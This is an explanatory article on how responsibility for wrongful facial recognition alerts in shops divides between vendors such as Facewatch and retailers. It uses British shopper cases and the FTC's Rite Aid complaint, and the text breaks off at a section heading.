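# Who is responsible when facial recognition wrongly identifies a shopper: the vendor or the retailer

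## How shops match faces and which firms take part

Retail facial recognition software compares the faces of people entering a shop with stored images of people whom shops suspect of theft, violence or abuse. When the software finds a close match, it alerts staff, who may watch the person or tell them to leave. Few retailers write this software themselves. Most buy it from a vendor and either run it themselves or have the vendor run it for them.

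That purchase divides the work between two firms. One supplies the system, and the other's employees accuse shoppers in person. Wrongly accused shoppers often cannot tell which firm should have tested the system beforehand, which should have watched for errors once it was running, and which must answer to them. In TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, an October 2026 feature on shoppers wrongly ordered out of British stores, Samuel Woodhams describes "a dizzying lack of clarity about who is to blame".

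A fair answer depends on which firm controls which part of the process, so the process comes first.

### From enrolment to approach

Face matching starts with enrolment, before the shopper arrives. Retail staff, who saw an incident or found it on CCTV, normally add the person's image and an allegation against them to a watchlist. This is the set of stored faces that the system compares with every visitor's face. The images generally come from the person's earlier visits to the store, according to *Private Sector Use of Live Facial Recognition*, a briefing from Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology.

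Software then converts the stored image into a template, a set of numbers that describes the features of the face. It also makes a template of each face it finds in video from a camera at the entrance. In *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, contrasts this with unlocking a phone. The phone's owner knows what is happening and offers one face for comparison with one template. A shop camera points at a whole space, and the software checks everyone in it against the list.

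The algorithm developer, the firm that built the matching software, decides how the software turns faces into numbers, and a shop manager has no say in it. But even a good method needs a usable picture, which depends on where the camera hangs and how well the doorway is lit. The ICO holds the organisation that uses the system responsible for those matters and says it should choose a suitable resolution and test the equipment. Facewatch, the vendor with the largest network of this kind in British shops, takes over part of that job by allowing installation only with equipment it has tested and vetted.

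Comparing two templates produces a similarity score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the system reports a match. A low threshold flags more innocent people who resemble someone on the list, while a high one misses more listed people. A retailer that runs its own system may be able to set the threshold, but Facewatch sets it for its customers. Facewatch states in its undated privacy notice that a second algorithm checks every match and that an alert goes out only if the similarity is at least 99% or one of the company's analysts considers the two faces the same. A 99% similarity score measures resemblance and does not mean a 99% chance that the faces belong to one person, although Facewatch describes the figure that staff see as a "percentage of certainty".

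Staff receive an alert when a visitor appears to be someone on the watchlist. A Facewatch alert includes the facial images, the date, the score, stored pictures of the listed person, the type of offence and any warning marker, such as one for violence. The company says it deletes the visitor's template immediately if there is no match.

A person is supposed to compare the images before anyone acts, and this review can happen twice, once at the vendor and once in the shop. Facewatch's notice describes the vendor's check somewhat inconsistently. In one passage, an analyst's opinion is an alternative to the 99% score, so a high-scoring match could apparently go out without anyone at the company looking at it. In another, a trained employee checks every alert. The company's June 2026 announcement, published in Asian Trader as *Facewatch to launch UK-first real-time police alert capability*, supports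 the second version. It describes two algorithms followed by human verification before the alert is sent, and claims an "operational accuracy" of 99.98%.

The retailer makes the second check. An employee compares the alert on the screen with the person in the shop and can click "no match" to remove it. Facewatch says its algorithms only filter possible matches, after which "humans take over". Big Brother Watch doubts that this human check is useful, because staff tend to trust the software over a shopper who protests.

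The last step is the shop's response to a confirmed alert, which happens without any vendor staff present. Retailers write their own procedures for this step, which can range from doing nothing to stopping the person. In practice, Big Brother Watch reports, a guard or shop worker generally approaches the person and tells them to leave. The guard may work for the retailer or for a security contractor, which would be another firm involved in the outcome.

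### Why two firms are often three

The vendor named on the poster by a shop's door may have licensed its matching software from another company. In 2023 Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*, drawing on a New York Times profile, reported that Facewatch licensed its facial recognition from Amazon and from RealNetworks, which makes SAFR. Each match therefore involved at least a developer, a vendor and a shop.

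It is less clear which software Facewatch uses today. Its privacy notice, whose date is uncertain, names Amazon's software as a secondary check "alongside our own software". "Our own" could mean software that Facewatch wrote, or software that it licenses and runs as part of its service. The 2026 announcement mentions two algorithms but names neither. The privacy notice is some evidence that Facewatch uses Amazon's software, but RealNetworks' role since 2023 is unknown.

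A false match is an alert in which the visitor is not the enrolled person. The engineers who could explain the error may work for a company that has no contract with the retailer and that the shopper has probably never heard of. The ICO tells organisations to talk to manufacturers, vendors and developers before they buy, and to ask how each has prevented bias in the product, which a retailer can do only if it knows who those companies are.

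Auror, a New Zealand company, runs a platform that retailers use to record and track crime. *Auror launches facial recognition tool in UK stores* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company's live tool uses the crime data a retailer already holds on the platform and connects to outside suppliers of facial recognition. Auror holds the records, another company matches the faces, and the retailer's staff act on the result. Retailers can also buy from more than one vendor, as the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid did.

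### One retailer's watchlist and a shared one

Auror supplies the matching technology for its live tool, and each retailer controls its own watchlist, including whose face is added. The retailer employs both the person who made the allegation and the person who acts on the alert, and it should also have the original footage. If an entry is wrong, there is little doubt that the retailer made it.

Facewatch, by contrast, alerts subscribers to people whom other organisations uploaded to a shared watchlist. When the ICO (2023) closed an investigation into the company, it described this "shared national facial recognition watchlist" as a key element of the service. The shops do not pass images to each other. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, told Biometric Update in 2022 that "Facewatch stores and shares all the data, not the stores" (*Facewatch counters Big Brother Watch’s biometric surveillance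 claims, plans expansion*).

Entries come mainly from the subscribing shops. Police forces with formal agreements can also upload them, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), an unsigned blog post that relies here on a 2022 legal complaint. A shop must supply both a formal witness statement to show that an offence took place and reasonable grounds for suspecting the person. Facewatch says it reviews every incident for both. It normally excludes people whom the software estimates to be under 18 or aged 80 and over, unless their recorded actions threaten someone's safety.

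Reasonable suspicion falls well short of proof. Big Brother Watch (2025) points out that a shop can list someone who has not been investigated or convicted. Facewatch refers to people "reasonably suspected" of crime in its privacy notice, but to alerts about a "known offender" in its trade announcements. A reviewer at head office can see whether a statement is complete and describes an offence, but will find it much harder to judge whether the shop worker picked the right customer out of the footage.

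In 2022 Facewatch shared entries among subscribers within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas. A circle with a 46-mile radius covers about 6,600 square miles, roughly four-fifths of the area of Wales. Those distances may no longer apply. After the ICO's investigation, one of its officials told the New York Times that Facewatch now shared information about fewer offenders and sent fewer alerts. In its current notice, the company refers to "a defined area relevant to the subscriber and the crime committed" without giving a mileage.

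Facewatch keeps an entry for up to 12 months from the person's last recorded incident, and a new report restarts that period. The period is two years for incidents involving weapons, assault causing bodily harm, or threats of either. Facewatch removes an incident if the outcome is a finding of no crime, a not guilty verdict or the end of proceedings. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't help people whose cases never reach the police, because those cases will never have such an outcome.

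Perhaps the most important fact for the question of responsibility is that subscribers can view only the incidents they uploaded themselves. A shop that receives an alert about another shop's entry gets the pictures, the offence type and any warning marker, but has to take the underlying allegation on trust. Fisher, who has Facewatch's service to sell, has warned that retailers who run their own lists miss "more than half of all alerts" because those alerts arise from incidents in other stores. The claim comes without published workings, but if it is right, most alerts on the network reach people who have no first-hand knowledge of the accusation.

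Facewatch also markets the arrangement as a way for shops to avoid legal burdens, because Facewatch is the "sole data controller". In data protection law, a controller is the party that decides why and how to use personal data. On its compliance page for customers, however, Facewatch describes shops as controllers too when they enter and use data.

### Live matching and later searches

Live matching compares faces as visitors walk in. The same kind of software can also search recorded footage or old photographs, which the trade calls retrospective facial recognition. Tesco has chosen the retrospective kind. Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s rolls out Facewatch LFR, Tesco gets retrospective with Auror* described a 40-store trial, announced in January 2026, in which Tesco collects CCTV of thefts and serious incidents through Auror's platform. Trained staff at a central Tesco Security Hub review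 the footage and can apply facial recognition to still images from it. The title of Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) indicates that the plan covered far more shops by the end of November.

In a later search, the reviewer has more time because no guard is waiting for an answer. An error won't get anyone removed from the shop immediately, but it could still link an innocent person to someone else's theft and pass the mistake on in a case file. Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, objects to both live and later searches and calls such systems "too often prone to serious errors".

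Live and retrospective facial recognition overlap somewhat, because faces from recorded footage can be added to the live watchlist. Facewatch keeps the faces its cameras detect for up to seven days, so a shop that discovers a theft later can still add the suspect.

### The scale of use in Britain

Live matching has spread quickly. Sainsbury's began a trial with Facewatch at two stores, in London and Bath, in September 2025. By the summer of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*, the system was running in more than 55 stores, and the company planned to add another 150 before Christmas. Sainsbury's credits the trial with a 46% fall in theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour. That figure comes from only two stores, but it helps to explain why the company expanded so quickly.

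Nearly 400 shops used Facewatch in 2023. Salivio (2026) reports in *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts* that more than 125 retailers, with thousands of stores between them, now use it. They include Home Bargains, Budgens, Sports Direct, garden centres and charity shops. According to company figures in Asian Trader (2026), Facewatch sent 252,943 alerts in 2024 and 516,739 in 2025. In 2026 the daily average reached 1,643, and May set a monthly record of 55,462. These figures count alerts sent, so they do not show how many different people the alerts concerned or how many of those people were innocent.

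Some large retailers have not adopted facial recognition. Paul Gerrard of the Co-op Group told a parliamentary committee in September 2024 that the company had no plans to use live facial recognition because it "cannot see what intervention it would drive helpfully". He also worried about violence against the staff who would have to confront people. Both practical concerns are about intervening after a match, which is the job of shop staff rather than the vendor.

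### Police as a further recipient

Until recently, only shop staff acted on Facewatch matches in real time. On 30 June 2026 the company announced that it would also alert police, within an average of four seconds, when the system matches one of "the most serious offenders" at a shop door. Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* notes that the company had reported an average response time of nine seconds in January. It is unclear whether the four seconds include the human check. If they do, the analyst has very little time to reject a wrong match.

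SmarterArticles reports that on 23 October Facewatch began live testing of a related product, "Facewatch Live", a free platform that gathers incident reports, CCTV and witness statements into case files for participating police forces. No force has publicly said that it takes part, and Facewatch declined to name those that do. These details are thinly sourced, though Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) confirms that a rollout is under way. Neither account establishes that the four-second alert is in operation yet.

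Facewatch presents the police link as a response to violent repeat offenders, whom shop workers have good reason to fear. Charlie Whelton of the civil liberties group Liberty objects that entering a shop is not a crime, even for someone staff have caught stealing before. Carlo expects images to reach police "with little context or oversight". An officer responding to an alert would be relying on a shop worker's allegation and a vendor's match without having seen the incident or the comparison. The government is planning a legal framework for police use of facial recognition, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, worries that it leaves out the private sector, where these matches would originate.

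## The different ways a shopper is wrongly identified

British shop staff have ordered innocent people out of stores for at least four reasons, and headline writers tend to blame facial recognition for all of them. Wrongful identification is the broad term for any case where a shop treats an innocent person as an offender. The software, the watchlist or the staff may have caused it. Different firms control these, so it makes sense to establish the cause before assigning blame.

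In a false match, the software mistakes one person for another. In a wrong enrolment, the software recognises the right face, but the shop had accused that person of something they did not do. In a wrong approach, the alert is correct, but staff confront a different visitor. An excessive response, such as a public accusation based on a possible match, goes further than the alert justified. It can make any of the other errors worse, and it can also happen to someone who really did steal.

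Most cases can be classified by whether the shopper's own face was on the watchlist and whether the camera's picture of the shopper set off an alert. If the shopper's face was on the list, that suggests they were wrongly enrolled. If it was not on the list but the picture set off an alert, the match was false. If it was not on the list and there was no alert, staff probably approached the wrong person. Facewatch supplied the system in every incident described below and holds both kinds of record, so the diagnosis usually depends on the vendor's account.

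### A false match in Manchester

In February 2024 a 19-year-old woman, whom campaigners call "Sara", went into a Home Bargains in Manchester. According to her account in Big Brother Watch's *Landmark legal challenges launched against facial recognition after police and retailer misidentifications* (2024), she had barely come through the entrance when a member of staff told her she was a thief and had to leave. Staff searched her bag, escorted her out and told her that shops across the country had banned her because of facial recognition.

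IBTimes UK's *UK Woman Mistaken As Shoplifter By Facewatch* reports that Sara took legal action against both Facewatch and Home Bargains. Facewatch then conceded the error. Big Brother Watch's *Shops’ use of live facial recognition* (2024) adds that the company admitted that both its technology and its "super-recogniser", a reviewer with an unusual talent for telling faces apart, had failed. Big Brother Watch supports Sara's claim, so it is not neutral, but Biometric Update's *Facewatch, Met police face lawsuits after facial recognition misidentification* also reports the concession, and a vendor has little reason to admit a mistake it did not make.

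Sara's case is the clearest false match among these incidents, and the vendor's human check failed to catch it. Such errors are understandable because a reviewer sees only pairs of pictures that the software has already judged similar, so the innocent people who reach the reviewer are the ones who look most like somebody on the list. Staff in the shop could still have caught the mistake by comparing the stored picture with Sara herself, but it is unclear whether anyone made that comparison.

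### Accurate matches to false accusations

On 29 April 2025, a member of staff at the B&M store in Cardiff Bay Retail Park stopped Byron Long, 66, and told him in front of other customers that he was barred because he was a thief. He had supposedly stolen goods worth £75 on 9 April. *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology* (Shipton, 2025) reports that CCTV of the earlier visit showed Long paying £7 for cat treats.

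The software correctly matched Long's face to a stored picture of Long. The error was made at the earlier visit, when somebody linked that picture to a theft. Neither firm has explained how this happened. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* suggests that another transaction may have been involved, which is a reasonable guess.

B&M and Facewatch both described the episode as human error. B&M apologised in a letter, saying that challenging suspected shoplifters was "an extremely difficult task" and that "sadly we don't always get it right". Facewatch's head of incident review told Long that authorised users submit the incident data and "must confirm the accuracy of the information provided". Facewatch suspended the user responsible.

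Facewatch also tells the public that it reviews every incident, and Big Brother Watch centred a complaint to the ICO on that contradiction. By February 2026 the regulator was seeking information from both companies, according to *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026). Either nobody at Facewatch looked at the evidence for the £75 theft, or somebody did and the evidence was too limited to reveal the mistake. A reviewer cannot tell from a still picture and a statement whether the man in the picture paid, but a clip of Long at the till would probably have settled that quickly.

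B&M staff told Long that the footage that disproved the accusation was three days from deletion when they confronted him, Biometric Update reports. Facewatch can keep an entry for a year, so if Long had returned a week later than he did, the accusation would still have been active but the footage would have been gone.

In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains in Chester asked Ian Clayton, 67, to leave after Facewatch's facial recognition system flagged him. When he contacted Facewatch, it sent him a photograph and an allegation that he had hidden items in a bag and stolen them (Donaldson, 2026, *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him*). After a review, the company deleted his details and told him he should not have been on its system. Home Bargains declined to comment.

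The headline of that article attributes the error to the technology, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, responding to the case, also referred to "errors in facial recognition systems". But Clayton was on the watchlist, so the match was apparently correct. Carroll (2026), in *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech*, summarises a Guardian report that supports this reading. After formally requesting his data, Clayton learned that he had been wrongly tied to a shoplifting incident.

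How the shop made its mistake remains unknown. Staff may have picked the wrong man out of footage of a real theft, or they may have seen Clayton put his own things in a bag and mistaken it for theft. According to Donaldson, Facewatch's moderators evaluate CCTV and witness accounts before they flag anyone. If they did so for Clayton, the vendor's staff also let a bad entry through.

When someone is wrongly added to a watchlist, comparing faces does not reveal the error, because the algorithm, the analyst and the guard can all correctly confirm that the visitor is the person in the picture. Better matching software would only find that person more reliably. Home Bargains staff in Greater Manchester escorted Danielle Horan out of two branches in 2025, and she later discovered an entry accusing her of stealing about £10 worth of goods, according to Asian Trader's *Woman faces humiliation as falsely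 marked as shoplifter*. Facewatch blamed human error in the store. By then, more than 35 people, including Horan, had told campaigners that they had been wrongly flagged, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2025). That figure counts people who contacted the group, and it does not separate bad entries from bad matches.

In another Home Bargains case, staff accused a 64-year-old woman, "Anna", of stealing paracetamol worth 39p, searched her bag and confiscated tablets that she says were her own. Big Brother Watch's *My mum is "scared to go shopping alone"* (2025) alleges that Facewatch then added her to its watchlist without independently verifying the shop's claim. This is one side's account of a contested complaint. Whether or not she took the tablets, the case raises the question of whether a suspected theft of 39p should put anyone on a shared watchlist. Anna's solicitor says that the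 ICO had told Facewatch to confine its system to serious or repeat offenders.

### Correct alerts and the wrong customer

On 27 January 2026, staff at Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, confused a shopper, Warren Rajah, with a listed offender who was in the store at the same time. They told Rajah to leave and confiscated his purchases. When he questioned this, they pointed to a sign about facial recognition, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*.

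Sainsbury's apologised and called the incident "a case of the wrong person being approached in store". Facewatch agreed, and said that its database had no entry or alert for Rajah. This is strong evidence that staff approached the wrong person, because the two companies' accounts are consistent and Sainsbury's was admitting a fault of its own staff.

Facewatch overstated its case, though, when it told Rajah that it "did not play any part" in the approach (quoted in Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*). Staff were apparently looking for an offender because Facewatch had alerted them to one. Without that alert, Rajah would presumably have paid and gone home. Facewatch could more defensibly have said that it played a part but was not at fault.

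The same mistake can happen at the door when several people come in together. Tech Times UK's *I Was Scared To Go Into a Shop* (2026) describes an incident that TechRadar uncovered, in which staff wrongly intercepted a woman after the system had identified people walking in behind her.

The case at Sainsbury's in East Dulwich on 6 August 2026 is harder to classify. Matt Arnold, 46, had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card at a self-service checkout and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol. Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* reports that two managers came over instead, refused to serve him because of an incident "earlier in the week" and asked him to leave. Arnold says a staff member told him that the AI had identified him and the cameras had flagged him. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial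 recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports that security staff approached him.

Sainsbury's apologised the next day and blamed "human error, not the facial recognition technology". Facewatch said it had sent "a correct alert" and that the retailer had mishandled and miscommunicated it. Neither company explained exactly what went wrong, so "correct" could mean two things. The alert may have been for another visitor, in which case staff approached the wrong man, as they had with Rajah. Or the system may have accurately matched Arnold to an entry that should never have existed.

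Arnold seems more likely to have been wrongly approached than wrongly added to the watchlist. Facewatch admitted a bad entry in Clayton's case but not in Arnold's, and both companies said the mistake happened after the alert. Either company could have settled the question by stating whether Arnold was on the watchlist.

### Responses that went further than the alert

An alert gives staff a reason to look again and perhaps to watch the person. It doesn't prove that the person stole anything, since Facewatch accepts reasonable suspicion as grounds for adding someone to its watchlist. Because each retailer sets its own procedure, staff in one shop could speak to the person quietly, while staff in another could publicly eject them after the same alert.

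Even if Sara had been the woman in the stored picture, searching her bag would have made little sense, because she had only just walked in and could hardly have taken anything on that visit. Staff also apparently threatened her with a nationwide ban that the system could not deliver, since Facewatch's subscribers shared entries only over a limited distance. Her case therefore involved both a false match, for which the vendor accepted blame, and an excessive response by the retailer's staff.

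In Cardiff, a B&M employee treated a suspicion as fact and declared Long guilty in front of other people. The store still had the footage that cleared Long, and checking it first would have prevented the confrontation. Checking footage is not always practical when there is a queue at the till and a guard is working alone, but Long was not accused of violence, and nothing in the published accounts suggests an emergency.

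Explanations matter most when staff have approached the wrong person. Rajah left the store without learning what he had supposedly done. If staff had shown him the picture, he could have pointed out that it was of somebody else, and they might have seen that themselves. Facewatch complained that Sainsbury's had "communicated" the Arnold alert badly, which suggests that the vendor, too, thinks things go wrong in the conversation with the shopper.

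### Whether "human error" explains these cases

The companies have attributed the misidentifications of Horan, Long, Rajah and Arnold to human error. According to Carroll, Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, also attributed the cases in the Guardian's report, including Clayton's, to human error and called such mistakes "extremely rare". Of the shoppers whose cases can be classified with any confidence, only Sara seems to have received an admission that the technology failed.

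Blaming human error has a good deal of truth to it. A perfect matching algorithm would not have helped Long, Clayton or Rajah, so critics are wrong to cite their cases as proof of inaccurate software. The explanation also reflects badly on the retailer, because the people who made the mistake are usually its own employees. That makes it more believable from Sainsbury's than from Facewatch, although Sainsbury's also has a large expansion of the system to protect.

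A company cannot reasonably blame a person for a mistake and say the system is fine if it has reassured the public by presenting human review as part of that system. Sainsbury's tells customers on its website that trained colleagues review every alert before any action, and Facewatch says much the same about its analysts. After Arnold's ejection, Sainsbury's repeated that "every match is reviewed by a trained manager". If managers did approach Arnold, the people who made the mistake may have been the ones meant to catch it.

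Isabelle Moeller, chief executive of the Biometrics Institute, an industry membership body, has written that "you cannot separate the use of biometric technology from the policy and process" around it. Rajah, speaking as a shopper, reached the same conclusion. He said in remarks that Eastern Eye published that the technology "still relies on there to be human intervention", and he blamed poor training for the harm to innocent people.

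The phrase "human error" also doesn't specify whether the person who made the mistake was working for the retailer or the vendor. The super-recogniser who confirmed the match with Sara was working on the side of the vendor, Facewatch, so the phrase would have partly described her case too, but the error would have been on Facewatch's side.

A fairer test is whether another careful employee, given the same picture, time and instructions, would probably have made the same mistake. If not, the employee made an individual error. If so, the more useful explanation is the decisions of whoever set those conditions.

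The picture in an alert matters most in cases where staff approach the wrong person. Facewatch's cameras cover the entrance, but Arnold was at the checkout when staff reached him, and Rajah was already shopping. Staff had to find one person in a supermarket some time after the alert. A close-up of a face on a guard's phone is not much help with that. A full-length picture from the same visit, showing the person's coat and bag, would be better. Facewatch says its alerts include facial images and stored pictures, but the stored pictures may show clothes from an earlier visit. It is unclear what the Sainsbury's staff saw. If they had only a picture of a face, the design of the alert contributed to the error, and another guard could easily repeat it.

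Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, puts the delay in the planned police service at about four seconds, and shops have their own reasons to want speed. A guard who reacts at the door can still see the person the camera saw, but has little chance to compare the pictures properly. Waiting allows a more careful comparison, but the guard may lose track of the right person. Staff confronted Sara almost immediately and Arnold only at the end of his shopping, both wrongly. A retailer's managers can ease the problem in advance by putting another employee at the entrance or by telling staff to do nothing when they are unsure.

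"Human error" is weakest as an explanation of wrong enrolments. Facewatch replied to Long that users must confirm that their information is accurate. This helps to identify who was at fault afterwards, but it doesn't show a reviewer whether the customer paid. Footage of the alleged theft, checked against the till record, might well have shown that. Either the vendor or the retailer could require this check before an entry goes live.

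With this change, shop workers would spend longer on each report, the vendor would need more reviewers, and some real thieves would stay off the list because the camera had a poor view. Retailers that face theft every day may find these drawbacks too great. That is defensible, but it is a choice about how many innocent people to accuse. The store user whom Facewatch suspended after the Cardiff incident presumably did not make that choice.

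The "human error" explanation is also weaker the second time it is used. The Independent reported that Sainsbury's had Facewatch in seven stores when staff ejected Rajah. By August it had the system in 55 and had wrongly ejected a second customer, again through "human error". Two known cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the companies have not said how many alerts those stores handled. But after a second incident, the instructions and the equipment deserve at least as much scrutiny as the employee. Sainsbury's seems to partly accept this. After a complaint, it asks Facewatch to suspend the system in that store while it investigates and, where needed, retrains staff or reviews its processes.

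The label may affect the accuracy figures too. Sainsbury's cited Facewatch's 99.98% accuracy rate in its statement about Arnold. If that figure measures only whether two faces belong to the same person, the alerts about Long and Clayton count as successes.

In some cases, the cause of the error can't be established. TechRadar reports that staff at a Budgens told a woman to leave for stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she and her husband had not been to that shop for months. If she is right, an ordinary mistake with that shop's recent footage is unlikely, which leaves a false match, staff approaching the wrong person, or a watchlist entry from another store. Big Brother Watch's *Financial Times* (2026) gives even less evidence of what went wrong when Lavinia McIntyre, a former police officer, was removed from a Budgens. When wrongly accused shoppers met the Labour MP Allison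 Gardner at the House of Commons, she asked whether one case came from a glitch in the algorithm, an honest mistake by a shop worker or something else. The vendor and the retailer hold the records needed to answer her question, but one firm rarely has them all.

| Failure | Who could most easily have prevented it | Evidence that would show the cause | Who holds that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | The vendor, if it sets the threshold and checks matches, as Facewatch does; otherwise the retailer that runs the system | The stored picture, the camera's picture of the shopper, the similarity score and the reviewer's decision | Mainly the vendor; shop staff see part of it in the alert |
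| Wrong enrolment | The retailer that made the accusation; after it, a vendor that reviews entries | Full footage of the alleged incident, till records, the witness statement and any notes of the vendor's review | The retailer has the footage and till records; the vendor has the submitted entry and its own review |
| Wrong approach | The retailer, with help from a vendor that supplies a clear picture from the current visit | The alert and its time, together with store footage of both the person it concerned and the person whom staff confronted | The vendor has the alert; the retailer has the footage |
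| Excessive response | The retailer and any security contractor | Footage of the encounter, staff accounts, the written procedure, training records and the wording of the alert | Mainly the retailer or its contractor; the vendor has the alert |

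## What care a retailer owes: the Rite Aid case

The companies in the British cases have mostly explained their mistakes themselves, without publishing the supporting records. A US regulator gave a much fuller account of how Rite Aid used facial recognition, quoting from the company's training materials, internal presentations and alert records.

On 19 December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and announced a settlement. The complaint alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition for years without taking reasonable steps to protect shoppers from false matches (FTC, 2023). Rite Aid denied this. Because the company settled, no court tested the FTC's allegations, although many of them rest on the company's own files.

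Two successive vendors supplied the facial recognition systems that Rite Aid used between 2012 and 2020, and the FTC charged neither. The FTC's case page lists only Rite Aid Corporation and a related company, Rite Aid Hdqtrs. Corp., as defendants.

### What happened in the stores

Rite Aid's staff, or vendors acting on its instructions, built a watchlist of "persons of interest". These included people suspected of crimes in its stores and people the police had asked businesses to look out for. The company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they added at least tens of thousands of people to the watchlist. Many of the pictures came from CCTV or employees' phones, and some were photographs of driving licences or of a face on a video screen. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

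When the software found a match, staff received an alert on a company phone with both pictures and an instruction. For most entries the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. For others, the instruction was to watch the person, escort a patient to the pharmacy or call 911. The alerts generally left out the similarity score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold.

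Rite Aid did not tell customers about the facial recognition programme, and it instructed employees not to reveal it to them or to the media. The public learned of it in July 2020 from a Reuters investigation, Dastin's *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores* (2020), which put the number of stores with the system at 200. That figure fits the FTC's remark that 130 stores were a majority of those stores.

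### When a business practice is unfair

The FTC accused Rite Aid of an "unfair" practice. Legally, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The company does not have to intend any harm. The FTC (1980) explained this test in a letter to two senators, and Congress wrote it into law in 1994, according to an FTC speech on the history of its power over unfair practices.

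The hardest question was probably whether the injury was substantial. In its 1980 letter, the FTC said that substantial injury usually involves money, or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". Much of what a wrongly accused shopper suffers is emotional. But in the letter's notes, the FTC accepted that a small harm to many people, or a significant risk of concrete harm, can be substantial. Emotional effects might also count in an extreme case with clear tangible injury.

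The FTC alleged that Rite Aid staff, acting on false matches, had followed people around stores, searched them, called the police and prevented them from buying medicines, including prescribed ones. It said staff had also accused people in front of their children, coworkers and employers, and in one case had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Her mother told Rite Aid that she had missed work because her daughter was so distressed. The FTC also pointed to the risk of wrongful arrest.

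According to the legal scholar Herrine, American regulators in these years began to rely less exclusively on informed consumer choice to justify their cases, and also appealed to values such as privacy and protection from harassment. The Rite Aid case fits that description, though the FTC would also have had a reasonable argument under the older approach, because shoppers were searched and refused medicines.

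Shoppers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid hid from them. A sign at the door, like those British shops display, would have weakened this part of the case, though perhaps not by much, because someone collecting a prescription can't always go elsewhere, and a person who has never stolen anything has little reason to expect a false match.

The FTC asserted in one sentence that the benefits of Rite Aid's facial recognition did not outweigh the harm, and it gave no figures for thefts prevented or staff protected. That would seem weak support for a charge of using the technology at all, since theft costs retailers money and shop workers do get hurt. But the FTC's charge was narrower: that Rite Aid had used it "without taking reasonable steps" to address its risks. On that reading, the relevant benefit is whatever Rite Aid gained by skipping the precautions, mainly some time and money. A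 retailer that had taken them could mount a much stronger defence.

### Risk and race

The FTC's first criticism of Rite Aid was that it had not properly considered what a false match would do to a customer. After a pilot, an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme identified only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance", which is a risk to Rite Aid. The company had instructed staff to eject people and call the police in response to an alert, so it could have foreseen the danger to shoppers without expert help.

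The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid never examined which shoppers would face most of that danger. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest racial group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. A store in an area where White people were not the largest group was therefore about six times as likely to have the system as a store elsewhere. Rite Aid had given priority to what it called "urban" areas and to stores along public transport routes. Theft may have influenced that choice, but the FTC gave no theft figures by store. The FTC did not need to prove that Rite Aid meant to discriminate.

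The FTC also found that alerts were significantly more likely to have low similarity scores in areas where the largest racial group was Black or Asian, as were alerts for entries with typically feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. This is good evidence of unequal risk, but it is indirect, because Rite Aid had not recorded enough outcomes to compare actual error rates. The FTC's press release nevertheless stated that the technology was more likely to produce false positives in stores in Black and Asian communities. The scores make that plausible, but a more careful statement would have fit the complaint better.

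In one incident, Rite Aid's system matched a Black woman to an entry whose picture employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake, which they could have caught by comparing the two pictures first. Rite Aid investigated the incident internally but, according to the FTC, did not change its policies to deal with the increased risk.

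### Testing and photographs

Before installing its first system, Rite Aid did not ask the vendor whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy, and it signed a contract in which the vendor disclaimed responsibility for misidentifications. It then ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring how often the alerts were wrong. Such a pilot can show that the cameras work and that staff receive the alerts, but not whether the alerts are safe to act on.

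By the time Rite Aid changed vendors, the FTC alleged, it knew or should have known that its existing system produced numerous false matches. It still neither requested nor received any test results from the new vendor before the pilot or the full launch. This is harder to excuse than the original omission, because a retailer new to facial recognition in 2012 might have assumed that the product worked, but Rite Aid could not reasonably assume that about the replacement after several years of false alerts.

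Rite Aid's policy required enrolment photographs to show an evenly lit face from straight on, with both ears equally visible, a neutral expression and no glasses. But staff regularly enrolled photographs that were blurred or badly lit, or that showed people looking away or wearing hats. An employee told a vendor that most of the camera images that staff enrolled were inadequate, partly because the cameras did not adjust to changing daylight and many of the crimes happened at night.

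Rite Aid's picture rules were roughly those for a passport photograph, which are hard to meet when the subject is a shoplifter who isn't posing. The company could have bought better cameras or enrolled far fewer people, but it told staff to enrol as many as possible, so they were bound to break the rules. The FTC treated this as a failure to enforce a policy, but Rite Aid also failed to notice that two of its policies were incompatible.

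### Training and monitoring

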